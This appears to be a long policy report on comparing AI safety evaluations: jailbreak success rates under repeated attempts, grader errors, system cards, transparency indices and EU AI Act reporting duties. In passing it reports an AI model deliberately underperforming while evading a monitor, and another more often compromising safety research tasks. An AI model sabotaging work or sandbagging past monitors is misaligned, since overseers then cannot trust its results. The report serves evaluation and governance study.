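| Every request succeeds 2% of the time | 2% | 18.3% | 86.7% |
| One request in ten succeeds 20% of the time, the others never | 2% | 8.9% | 10.0% |
| One request in 50 always succeeds, the others never | 2% | 2% | 2% |

The top and bottom rows are the extremes. If attempts at the same request are independent and attackers don't learn from their failures, any model with a one-attempt rate of 2% will have a rate between 2% and 86.7% after 100 attempts. That range is so wide that the one-attempt rate is close to useless for predicting what a persistent attacker could do. The remedies also differ, because a developer can find the few bad requests in the bottom row and train the model to refuse them, but has no particular request to fix in the top row.

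Even published studies compare rates based on different numbers of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a study that compared two attacks on a Llama 2 model and reported success rates of 89% for the new attack and 31% for an established one. For the new attack, the researchers generated 392 answers to each request, eight under each of 49 settings, and counted a success if the best answer passed. The established attack got one answer per request. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries.

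The Microsoft team then tested the effect of repetition alone by sending the 160 flawed prompts to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each, without any jailbreak and with the randomness of its answers set high. For 83% of the prompts, at least one answer counted as a success. The team that wrote the prompts had reported 31% with one answer per prompt, and 88% for the best of 17 jailbreaks. The two teams used different graders, and some of the prompts were harmless, so I would not read the 83% as a measure of danger. The result does suggest that much of the success credited to clever jailbreaks may come from repeated attempts.

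*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect with 50 harmful requests and no jailbreak. When a Llama 2 model answered each request once, none of the three graders counted any successes. When it answered each request 100 times, one grader counted a success for every request and another for half of them. On a different model, one attack's success rate was 32 percentage points higher than another's, but 50 points lower once the researchers limited both to five answers per request. They had also simplified how the first attack searched for prompts, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal. These models are small and old, and their exact rates won't carry over to current ones, but more attempts will still give an attack more chances to succeed.

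Most attacks also have their own settings, such as the number of conversation rounds. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) criticises jailbreak papers for testing only a few of the possible settings. The success rate at the best setting overstates how well the attack typically works. It can also understate the total danger, because an attacker who tries every setting may succeed with requests that fail at the best one.

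### Graders

In experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, attacks that used translation succeeded 96.0% of the time according to a grader that only looked for refusal phrases, but 2.7% of the time according to a language model that judged whether the answers were specific and convincing. The researchers read 50 of the answers and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English. The first grader had counted these as successful attacks because they contained no refusal.

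With one of the other attacks, the choice of grader even changed which model looked safest:

| Grader | Llama 2 | Vicuna | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of refusal phrases | 88% | 96% | 90% |
| Classifier trained on human preferences | 60% | 44% | 34% |
| Language model with scoring instructions | 8% | 34% | 20% |

Llama 2 is the easiest of the three models to break by the classifier's scores and the hardest by the language model's. The researchers didn't compare the graders with human labels for each answer, so it isn't clear which ranking is right. Each percentage also comes from only 50 requests. Still, two developers who picked different graders could have honestly published opposite conclusions about Llama 2.

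Even a fairly accurate grader distorts low success rates. Suppose attackers succeed 1% of the time, and the grader catches 90% of the successes but wrongly counts 2% of the failures as successes. The reported rate will be 0.90 × 1% + 0.02 × 99% = 2.88%, almost three times the true rate, and more than two thirds of the reported successes will be false alarms. If the developer then halved the true rate to 0.5%, the reported rate would fall only to 2.44%. Repeated attempts increase the distortion. If a model never gave harmful help and the grader's mistakes were independent, the grader would still record at least one success on 86.7% of requests after 100 attempts at each.

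A reader could calculate the true rate from the grader's error rates, but would need those rates for each model separately. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time against each of two models, and the grader is 80% accurate on both. The expected measured rates are 46% for the first model and 60% for the second, because the grader misses more successes on the first and raises more false alarms on the second. Another team saw a similar difference in practice, where its graders often mistook a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one but rarely made that mistake with other models.

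Accuracy also depends on how clear the cases are. OpenAI uses a monitor to find misbehaviour by coding agents. In a test, the monitor caught 97.6% of 21 transcripts that OpenAI staff had labelled as serious. On 63 borderline transcripts, it caught 69% at the same level of severity. A developer whose model misbehaves subtly could therefore report a lower rate than one whose model misbehaves blatantly, even if both use the same monitor.

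### What the percentage counts

OpenAI reported that individual claims by GPT-5.5 were 23% more likely to be factually correct than those by GPT-5.4, but that its responses contained a factual error only 3% less often. GPT-5.5 makes more claims per response, so it has more chances to get one wrong. If 1% of a model's claims are false and the errors are independent, an answer with ten claims will contain at least one error 9.6% of the time, and an answer with 20 claims 18.2% of the time. A developer could truthfully advertise a lower error rate per claim while users barely noticed a difference.

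For its simulated conversations about mental health, OpenAI reports the share of the model's messages that comply with its policies, rather than the share of conversations. If 99% of messages comply and each conversation contains 20 model messages, up to one in five conversations could include a violation. For jailbreaks, OpenAI reports the defender's worst-case success rate, which is stricter than an average over all attacks.

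### Model versions and safeguards

Anthropic's announcement *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model with different safeguards. When a user asks Fable 5 about certain sensitive topics, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. This happens in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but it would presumably happen much more often in a test made up of hacking requests, so Fable 5's safety score on that test could largely measure Opus 4.8.

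The blogger paddo (2026) reports in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 differ by 5.1 points on Terminal-Bench, a test of computer tasks, although their weights are identical. He attributes the gap to cybersecurity safeguards that interfered with unrelated tasks. He also notes that in Anthropic's attack tests, every successful attack ran on the fallback model. To compare Fable 5.1 with a rival, an outsider would need to know which model produced each answer.

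Developers often carry results over from one version of a model to another. Anthropic measured a low level of misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5 and concluded that the level in Fable 5 would be similar. OpenAI generally treats GPT-5.5's safety results as a guide to GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses the same model with more computing power per answer. It tests Pro separately where it thinks the extra computing power could matter. Both assumptions are reasonable for behaviour that comes from the model itself, but weaker for anything that depends on safeguards or the amount of computing power used.

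Simple labelling errors can distort a comparison just as much. Two days after publishing the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card, Anthropic corrected "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections. Outside testers may also receive a different version of a model from the one the public gets. According to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the version that Anthropic gave to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, was better at AI research than the one it released. A capability test on the stronger version would overstate what the released model can do, which is the safer error, but a test of safeguards or behaviour could make the released model look either safer or less safe than it is.

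### When a card reports zero failures

If a model has a measured failure rate of 0% in 300 independent trials, its true failure rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, a tester would have a 5% chance of seeing no failures, since 0.99^300 is about 0.05. When there are no failures, dividing three by the number of trials gives the approximate upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval. To bring that limit down to 0.1%, a developer would need about 3,000 trials without a failure.

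This also assumes that the trials resemble real use. Ten runs on each of 30 prompts are less informative than 300 different prompts, because the model may respond similarly to repeats of the same prompt. OpenAI reports zero attacks on the honeypot by GPT-6 Astra but doesn't give the number of trials, so readers can't calculate even this rough limit.

Small differences between rates are also unreliable when counts are low. Two successes in 100 trials give a rate of 2%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 7%. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 articles on AI benchmarks, which found that only 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

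### An attempt to compare ten models

Ulurmak and Kurban also tried to put public evidence on ten models into one table. They used seven indicators: capability, resistance to one attack attempt, resistance to 100 attempts, sycophancy, privacy, transparency, and how far outsiders can audit the model. They converted each indicator to a scale from 0 to 1, but warned that this does not make the test procedures equivalent. They found no broad safety protocol that developers had applied consistently to all ten models.

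Much of the table isn't direct measurement either. It marks 13 of its 70 cells as estimates, but a second table, which lists the source of each value, labels 27 cells as estimated, including resistance to 100 attempts for eight of the ten models. The paper describes the two sets of labels as distinct because some values combine reported and estimated parts, but that doesn't explain why so many values for 100 attempts are marked as estimates in only one table. The higher count is probably the safer guide to how much is missing.

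Claude Opus 4.5 is the only model in the survey with reported values for both one attempt and 100 attempts. Converted back into attack success rates, they are 5% and 63%. Even if both came from the same test, nobody could have calculated the 63% from the 5%. The rate after 100 attempts could have been anywhere from 5%, if attacks only worked on a fixed set of weak spots, to 99.4%, if attempts were independent and all requests equally difficult.

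The missing values can change a ranking. With one attempt, attackers succeed 5% of the time against GPT-5.3 and 16% against Llama 4. With 100 attempts, the rates in the table are 60% for GPT-5.3 and 48% for Llama 4, so Llama 4 appears safer. But the second table lists both 100-attempt figures as estimates, so the reversal has little support. Ulurmak and Kurban advise against using the table as a ranking.

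Tables in system cards can mix procedures in the same way. According to the marketing site Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic's coding comparison for Fable 5 copied scores from competitors' cards instead of retesting the models. That comparison measured capability, but copied safety scores would be at least as hard to interpret.

### Can outsiders check the numbers?

Many of these problems would matter less if outsiders could rerun a developer's tests on several models, but *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* suggests that they often can't. The analysis comes from the Centre for AI Security and Safety (CAISS) at Simula, a Norwegian research institute. CAISS researchers compared the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google, but they didn't test the models. Simula's *CAISS reports* page lists the full study as *The Claude Fable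 5 & Mythos 5 System card: A Detailed Analysis*.

Simula's researchers found that outsiders could not reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results. Some relied on internal testing software or private evaluation methods, and others on large computing budgets or settings that Anthropic doesn't offer to customers. When Simula published its summary, outsiders couldn't test the models at all, because Anthropic had shut down both models worldwide to comply with a US export control order. Simula found similar obstacles across the industry. It judged that Anthropic disclosed more than OpenAI and Google about comparisons with competitors and about contamination, which occurs when a model has seen test material during training. But Anthropic had stopped disclosing some contamination details it used to provide.

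Simula also criticised how Anthropic presented bad news. The UK's AI Security Institute had found that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older models to compromise safety research tasks. Resistance to prompt injection and the handling of self-harm risks had also worsened. Anthropic reported all this in the card, but Simula thought it did so quietly, beneath a reassuring headline. The sevenfold increase is worrying, but it is hard to judge without the underlying rates, because a rise from 0.1% to 0.7% and one from 10% to 70% are both sevenfold. It also seems to conflict with Anthropic's own finding that misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5 was low and similar to that of Opus 4.8, though both results could be correct because the two organisations tested different situations.

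Simula saw comparable regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5, and the card partly supports this. OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.5 performed "on par" with GPT-5.4 on difficult requests, but it scored lower in six of the nine categories, including hate, the category with the faulty test cases. OpenAI added that most of the regressions were not statistically significant, but the table doesn't include the sample sizes or confidence intervals needed to check that.

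Simula found that Anthropic had added a background safeguard that reduced the model's performance on some advanced tasks, without explicitly telling users. Even an outside tester with a perfect copy of Anthropic's tests might therefore get a lower score than Anthropic and blame the test, unable to see the safeguard that caused it. Simula's Michael Riegler, who led the analysis, argues for testing the whole system that people use, including its filters and tools, as well as the model. That would bring the results closer to real use, but two developers would have to describe more components before anyone could compare their numbers.

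## How much do developers leave out?

Most large AI developers publish capability scores for their models, but far fewer publish safety test results. Several research groups have measured this gap, either by checking developers' documents against a checklist or by asking experts to grade the companies. They used only material that was public or that companies agreed to make public, so their work doesn't show what regulators receive.

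One of these projects, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, has run since 2023. ("Foundation model" means roughly the same as the AI Act's "general-purpose AI model".) In the third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 items, giving a point for each item a company disclosed about its main model. The average score was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024. The project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), lists no edition after December 2025.

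### Capabilities and risks

Of the 13 companies, 12 published results of capability tests. Only four tested for risks before release and published the results at launch: AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI. The table shows how many companies disclosed each item.

| Item disclosed | Capabilities | Risks | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A list of those the company worked on or considered | 7 | 9 | 8 |
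| Test results | 12 | 4 | 3 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the tests | 2 | 1 | 0 |

More companies listed the risks they had considered than the capabilities they had trained for, but most didn't give numbers for the risks. Wan and colleagues suggest this is because capability scores help to sell a model, whereas risk results could expose the company to lawsuits.

Five of the 100 indicators deal directly with risk. They cover the list of risks, the test results, the materials for repeating the tests, and the outsiders who tested the model. Companies earned 32% of these points on average. IBM earned all five, AI21 Labs, Anthropic and OpenAI earned three each, and Google and Meta earned one each. Alibaba, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI earned none. The scores apply to models current in May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 3. Meta and xAI have published more about safety since then.

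According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, almost all leading developers report results on public capability benchmarks, but few do so on public benchmarks for safety, fairness and similar concerns. AI News noted that most entries in the report's table of these safety and fairness benchmarks are empty. Claude Opus 4.5 is the only model in the table with results on more than two benchmarks, and GPT-5.2 is the only one with a result on StrongREJECT, a public jailbreak test.

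This count leaves out tests that developers write for themselves, such as OpenAI's Production Benchmarks. A developer may still have tested a model with an empty entry, but readers have no published score on a shared test to compare with a rival's. Such scores are probably the most useful thing to count for anyone interested in whether measurement procedures are converging.

Disclosure is especially thin for AI agents, which carry out tasks such as booking travel or processing invoices. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for 45 pieces of information about each of 30 widely used agents, using what was available at the end of 2025. They found nothing for 135 of the 240 safety entries (56%). The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* puts the total number of empty entries at 198 out of 1,350, while a version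 of the paper puts it at 227. On either count, safety accounts for more than half of the empty entries but only 18% of all entries.

For 25 of the 30 agents, developers disclosed no internal safety results, and 23 agents had no data from outside testers. Only four had a system card of their own: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Agents that operate a web browser work with the least human supervision but had the most gaps, with 64% of safety entries empty, compared with 43% for chat agents.

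Staufer and colleagues gave no credit for safety evidence about the underlying model. A firm that builds an agent on Claude could reasonably point to Anthropic's system card, and the agent may be better tested than the index suggests. But an agent's tools, memory and permissions also affect what it does, so tests of the model can't fully replace tests of the agent.

Shorter model cards follow a similar pattern. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) analysed 100 cards on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, computing requirements and evaluation metrics. About 65% covered safety evaluation, 60% bias, and 20% interpretability (whether people can understand how a model reaches its answers). A caption in the paper puts safety-critical categories "often" below 50%, but by the figures in the text only interpretability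 falls that low. The stronger finding is that many cards mentioned safety without giving any details.

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on the same platform in January 2026. Almost all had a card, and 75.2% had fields specifically about safety. A keyword search found terms related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers in the documentation of 256 models. It seems unlikely that developers tested that many models for such dangers. A keyword search can't distinguish a test result from a standard warning, and Chae and colleagues found that many safety sections offered only general disclaimers.

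These figures aren't good evidence that model cards have improved, even though they look better than the patchy evaluation sections that Liang and colleagues found in 2024. That study's sample of about 32,000 cards was far larger and presumably included many models that hardly anyone used.

### Why the average transparency score fell

Stanford HAI cites the fall in the Foundation Model Transparency Index as evidence that AI companies grew less transparent. Most of the fall, however, comes from a change in which companies the researchers scored. Between the 2024 and 2025 editions, five companies left the list and four joined. The published scores allow a rough breakdown:

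| Change | Effect on the average |
|---|---|
| Five companies left, most of them presumably high scorers | About −3 points |
| Nine returning companies scored lower on average | −5 to −6 points |
| Four low-scoring companies joined | About −8.5 points |

The newcomers were DeepSeek (32 points), Alibaba (26), Midjourney (14) and xAI (14). Without them, the 2025 average would have been 49. If every returning company had kept its old score, the newcomers alone would have lowered the average to about 45, accounting for roughly three quarters of the fall.

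The drop of five or six points among the returning companies reflects both real changes in disclosure and changes in the test. Of the 100 indicators, nine are unchanged, 36 are revised and 55 are new. Some standards also became stricter. Companies could previously earn a point by vaguely describing what their model could do, but now they have to list the capabilities they specifically trained for. To get credit for a reproducible test, they must publish the code and prompts.

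Other changes made points easier to earn. For example, the researchers now ask for a company's five largest data sources in each category instead of all of them. Wan and colleagues give no figure for the effect of the new indicators, and it can't be calculated from the published scores because no year's disclosures were scored with both the old and new indicators.

The source of the information also changed. All nine returning companies prepared their own reports in 2024. In 2025, Anthropic and Mistral did not, so the researchers compiled reports for them, mainly from public documents. The scores of the other seven fell by less than two points on average, but some changed much more. IBM gained 31 points and Writer 16, while OpenAI lost 14 and Meta 29.

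Some companies clearly withdrew information. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the computing power and energy used in training, and OpenAI stopped naming its computing provider. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4. Most of Wan and colleagues' examples concern how companies build their models, but a few concern safeguards. For instance, OpenAI explained in some detail how it enforced its usage policies for GPT-4, but only briefly for o3. The index is therefore good evidence that particular companies became more secretive, but weak evidence that safety reporting got worse across the industry.

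### Which developers disclose more

A model's developer predicts its documentation much better than its popularity does. When Chae and colleagues compared the text of the 500 model cards, cards from the same developer tended to cluster together. Cards for models from Meta and Google contained many safety keywords, while those for Alibaba's Qwen models contained few. Downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in governance-related keywords, so users evidently aren't forcing developers to document the most widely used models.

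The Foundation Model Transparency Index also shows that companies facing similar pressures disclose very different amounts. IBM scored 95, the highest score in the project's history, and earned all the available points for disclosing how it built its model. Midjourney and Mistral earned none of those points. Competition and lawsuits over training data give all developers reasons for secrecy, but IBM's score suggests that disclosure is still possible.

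The type of customer may explain part of the difference. Four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68 points, compared with 30 for seven that serve both businesses and consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that a business building on a model takes on some of its risks and therefore wants more information. This explanation is plausible but not well tested, since the first group has only four companies and one of them is IBM.

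The researchers also compared which items each pair of companies disclosed. Two companies can match because they disclose the same things or because both disclose very little, and a simple count of matches doesn't show which, so a high count doesn't establish convergence. Anthropic and OpenAI got the same result on 85 of the 100 indicators, and Anthropic disclosed all but two of the items that OpenAI did. xAI and Midjourney matched on 88, but both had scored only 14 points, so they were bound to match on at least 72.

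Even when developers cover the same subject, they rarely organise it the same way. Mamirov and colleagues counted 947 different section names in the documentation they examined. Information on how to use a model appeared under 97 headings, and information on evaluation under 52.

### Why the scores disagree

xAI gets about 80% from Mamirov and colleagues, 14 out of 100 from Wan and colleagues, and an F in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). For that index, published in July, the nonprofit asked seven experts to grade nine companies on 37 indicators of safety practice and disclosure. Anthropic had the highest overall grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

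All three verdicts on xAI could be fair. Safety evaluation and critical risks make up 45% of Mamirov and colleagues' score, and xAI's documentation for Grok 4.1 concentrates on refusals, resistance to attack and dangerous uses. Wan and colleagues assessed an earlier model, Grok 3, and gave a third of their points for information on data, computing and other resources, about which xAI disclosed very little. The Future of Life Institute's panel also judged whether xAI's safety work was adequate. It found that xAI had no procedure linking a breached risk threshold to a decision about release.

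Each method leaves something out:

| Study | Sample | What earns credit | What the method can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | 13 companies | Disclosures that meet a written standard | The relative importance of items, which all count equally |
| Future of Life Institute | 9 companies | Practice and disclosure that impress an expert panel | The reasons behind a grade, because reviewers choose their own weights and their individual grades are private |
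| Staufer and colleagues | 30 agents | Information about the agent itself | Safety evidence about the underlying model |
| Mamirov and colleagues | 100 model cards, plus 50 models scored automatically | Detailed coverage of a topic | Whether the reported tests were any good |
| Chae and colleagues | 500 open-weight models | Safety fields and keywords | The difference between a test and a disclaimer |
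| Stanford HAI | Leading models | Results on selected public benchmarks | Tests that developers design themselves |

The Foundation Model Transparency Index weights all its indicators equally, so it gives a company as much credit for publishing the organisation chart of its AI teams as for publishing the results of its risk tests. A company could therefore improve its score considerably without disclosing anything more about safety.

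Automated scoring has its own weaknesses. Mamirov and colleagues had three language models vote on whether each topic was detailed, mentioned or absent. Scoring all 50 models cost less than $3, so it would be easy to repeat for every new release. But the paper gives the number of topics as 23 while its scoring table lists 36, and the grading models may make the same kinds of mistakes that distort attack success rates. The broad results are still informative. The 50 models lost 148 of a possible 200 points for information on deception, the largest loss on any topic.

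Scores also depend on how much a company cooperates. In the Foundation Model Transparency Index, the seven companies that prepared their own reports averaged 54 points, while the other six averaged 25. Some of the gap probably reflects general openness, because the cooperative companies also did better on six items that anyone could check without their help. But cooperation itself also raises scores. After companies saw and responded to their initial scores, the average rose by almost 10 points.

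The Future of Life Institute's results may have a similar bias. The five companies that answered its survey (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai) took the top five places. Engaging with the survey raises a company's score on one indicator, and the answers gave the panel extra evidence. Supporting an October 2025 statement on superintelligence raises the score on another indicator, so a company's grade depends on its public positions as well as its testing.

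Changing the questions can also change the result. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, scored 39 models from 13 providers on 21 documentation questions drawn from the AI Act. The average was 26.9 out of 42, or 64%. Apertus 70B, which its Swiss developers designed with the Act in mind, scored highest, with 38. Two of Meta's Llama 3.2 models scored 31 out of 42, or 74%, whereas Meta scored 31 out of 100 for Llama 4 in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. The two scores cover different models as well as different questions, so neither shows how transparent Meta is in general.

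### Why a complete report doesn't mean a safe model

A developer usually gets credit for publishing a test result, whether good or bad. For its risk evaluation, IBM reported seven scores on a test of harmful answers, ranging from 0.81 for leaking personal information to 0.87 for deception, where higher is better. Scores of 0.30 would have met the same disclosure requirement. Wan and colleagues assessed Granite 3.3, but the scores they quote are labelled Granite 3.0.

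More disclosure can make a model look worse. If OpenAI had left the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attacks out of its card for GPT-6 Astra, the model would have seemed safer but behaved the same.

The Future of Life Institute grades AI companies separately on information sharing and on several kinds of safety work. Anthropic received a B+ for information sharing, a C+ for risk assessment and a D+ for existential safety, which covers its plans and research for keeping very advanced AI under control. None of the nine companies did better on risk assessment than on information sharing. The comparison is rough because the information-sharing grade also covers matters such as how a company engages with proposed regulation. Still, the panel evidently thought the leading companies were better at describing their safety work than at doing enough of it.

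A developer can also fill every section of a report with results from tests that are too easy. On AILuminate, a public safety benchmark, several leading models earned ratings of "Good" or "Very Good" in ordinary use, but every model tested did worse when attackers tried to jailbreak it. A developer could complete the safety evaluation section by publishing only the first rating.

Researchers who only score documents against a checklist also can't tell whether the published numbers are right, because they never run the models. The co-chairs of the AI Index at Stanford HAI warn that independent testing doesn't always confirm what developers report.

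## What does the AI Act require for general-purpose models, and who sees the reports?

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them for severe risks and document the results, which go to the AI Office rather than the public. Developers who sign the Code of Practice promise to give the AI Office far more detail than the Act specifies and to publish a short summary in some cases.

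| Document | Source of the duty | Safety test results | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Act | Yes, but in detail only for models with systemic risk | AI Office and national authorities, on request |
| Information for firms that build on the model | Act | Not on the minimum list | Those firms |
| Summary of training content | Act | No | The public |
| Model Report | Code | Yes, in detail | AI Office, without having to ask |
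| Summary of the Model Report | Code | High-level description | The public, in some cases |

### Documents for regulators and for other firms

*Article 53* of the AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, including the evaluation results. Annex XI lists the minimum contents. Its first section, which applies to all providers, includes the model's intended tasks, design, training data, computing power and energy use, but has no separate entry for safety tests. Providers of models outside the systemic-risk class must therefore document their evaluation results, but the Act doesn't specify which evaluations to run or how to report them.

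Article 53 lets the Commission adopt delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, that set measurement and calculation methods to make documentation "comparable and verifiable". This power covers Annex XI in general but specifically mentions the entries on computing power and energy use, which are fairly easy to compare once everyone measures them the same way. The wording doesn't clearly stop the Commission from using the power for safety evaluations too, although that would be a bolder step.

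Firms that build products on a model get a different document. The European Commission's *Annex XII* page lists what it must contain, including the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, architecture, input formats and licence, and information on the data used for training and testing. Evaluation results are not on the list, but Article 53 requires the document to give these firms a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations.

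The list entitles a firm that builds a tool for ranking job applicants to know how much text the model can take in at once, but not how often the model scores equally good applicants differently. The firm could argue that it can't understand the model's limitations without such figures, and the provider could reply that Article 53 protects its trade secrets. In practice, the provider may just point to its public system card. The Commission can amend both annexes to keep up with the technology, so it could add test results to the list.

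Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights and architecture do not have to produce either document unless the model poses systemic risk.

### Extra duties for the most capable models

*Article 55* of the Act (in the Future of Life Institute's online copy) requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". Providers must also carry out and document adversarial testing, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft and tampering.

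The phrase "standardised protocols" in Article 55 is the closest the Act comes to requiring a common measurement procedure for these models. But the article doesn't name any protocols, and it can be hard to keep a protocol both standardised and state of the art. Developers and standards bodies need time to agree on a test, and by then models may score too well for it to be useful, as OpenAI's did on its standard test of harmful requests.

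Section 2 of Annex XI, which applies only to these providers, requires a detailed description of evaluation strategies and results, including the criteria, the metrics and the method for identifying the model's limitations. Providers can use public protocols or other methods. Alder, the invented developer from earlier sections, would therefore have to explain its 4% attack success rate to the AI Office if asked, but could keep measuring it in its own way.

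### Confidentiality

Articles 53 and 55 both apply the confidentiality rules in Article 78 to the documents that authorities obtain. According to the European Commission's *Recital 167* page, officials should protect intellectual property, confidential business information, trade secrets and national security interests, among other things. The AI Office therefore can't simply publish the reports it receives.

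Some lawyers worry that secrecy will obstruct regulators too. Ian Gauci, managing partner of the Maltese law firm GTG, argues in *Secrecy Without Oversight* (2025) that a company can claim trade secrecy with little evidence and so delay an authority that wants to see its documents. He wants companies to justify such claims within 30 days or disclose the material to the authority in a secure setting. He relies on a February 2025 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit-scoring company could not use trade secrecy as a blanket reason for refusing to explain its decisions.

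This criticism is less convincing for general-purpose models, because the Commission can fine a provider that withholds documents and the Code requires signatories to hand over their reports unredacted. Gauci's distinction between public and confidential disclosure is more useful here, since trade secrets can justify keeping the details of a test from competitors but are a poor reason to keep them from officials who are bound to secrecy. The judgment also does little to help researchers compare two models, because it concerned a person's right to understand an automated decision about them.

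### Powers and fines

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the AI Office's three enforcement powers as an escalating series.

Under Article 91, the Commission can request the documents that providers draw up under Articles 53 and 55, and anything else it needs to assess compliance (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information*). A panel of independent scientists that advises the AI Office can prompt such a request. The panel can also ask to see the answers if it needs them for its work, with due regard for trade secrets (SpringLex, *Article 15 Request for assistance of the AI Office*, 2025). A few outside experts may therefore read material that other researchers can't.

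Under Article 92, in the version on ai-act-law.eu, the AI Office can evaluate a model when the documents aren't enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks. It must first consult the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states, and the Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing. If the AI Office ran the same test on several models, it would have the comparable figures that system cards lack, but Article 92 doesn't oblige it to test every model or publish a ranking.

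Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a risk that raised serious concern in an evaluation, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 93 Power to Request Measures*).

Fines can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *Article 101* in the European Commission's edition. The maximum is therefore €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion, and €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million. The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, gives incomplete or misleading information, or refuses access to a model for an evaluation. It must first give the provider a chance to respond, and the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

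The Commission must also take a developer's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. This gives developers a reason to sign the Code, although Article 101 doesn't specify how much those commitments affect the amount.

### A standard form, but not for safety results

The Code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The Transparency chapter includes a Model Documentation Form, which the European Commission (2025) describes as "user-friendly". The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) introduced the form so that signatories could record the necessary information in one place.

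This form is the clearest example of a common format in the EU's rules for general-purpose models, but it doesn't cover the documents needed to compare safety results. The final Transparency chapter, which the European Commission (2025) published in July, covers the first section of Annex XI and Annex XII. The evaluation results in the second section of Annex XI fall under the Safety and Security chapter, which lists what signatories must report but includes no form. Two signatories could therefore describe their models' architecture in the same format but report their cyberattack tests in completely different ones.

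*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, applies only to models with systemic risk. It sets out ten commitments, the seventh of which is the Model Report. The Commission appointed the independent experts who wrote the chapter, according to their statement on the Future of Life Institute's site.

### What goes into a Model Report

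Signatories first describe the model and how they intend it to behave (Measure 7.1). The description includes the topics on which the model should refuse requests and its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a user's first message.

They then have to justify in detail their decision to go ahead (Measure 7.2). They explain why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margin they allowed, and name the foreseeable conditions under which this justification would no longer hold. The AI Office can use those conditions to hold a developer to its argument. If Alder wrote that its safeguards were sufficient as long as nobody could download the model, it would have to update its report if the model leaked.

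Measure 7.3 covers test results. Signatories must provide all results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, including unfavorable ones. For each evaluation, they describe the tasks, how they ran and scored the test, and how they elicited the model's abilities. They compare scores across model versions and test settings, and with human baselines where that makes sense. They must also compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from the fully elicited model, which shows how much the decision to release depends on the safeguards working.

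These requirements would fill most of the gaps in OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra. Of the eight details a reader needs to interpret a safety score, Measure 7.3 explicitly covers scoring, elicitation, human baselines and model versions. The number of attempts should appear in the description of how the test ran. Other parts of the report cover outside testers and the reasons for accepting the risk. The requirements are weakest on sample size and statistical uncertainty, which the chapter mentions only as examples of good practice.

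Signatories also have to include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, to help the AI Office interpret the results itself. Five samples are enough to see what a test looks like, and perhaps to notice that a grader is counting translated requests as successful attacks, but too few to check a low failure rate. If attacks succeed 4% of the time, the chance of seeing at least one success in five random samples is 1 − 0.96^5, or about 18%. The AI Office would need 74 samples for a 95% chance. It can ask for more, and even if it doesn't, signatories must add transcripts that materially affect the understanding of a risk.

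The rest of the report covers the safeguards and their limitations, protection against theft, and plans for developing the model over the next six months. Signatories attach any available reports from outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows (Measure 7.4). They also tell the AI Office about changes that affect risk management more widely (Measure 7.5). One of the chapter's examples is a model's chain of thought becoming harder for people to read. OpenAI's finding that a monitor could rarely catch GPT-6 Astra deliberately underperforming seems to be the kind of information Measure 7.5 is meant to cover.

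Small and medium-sized companies can give less detail. A signatory can cover several models in one report if it can't explain its work on one model without referring to the others.

### When the AI Office receives it

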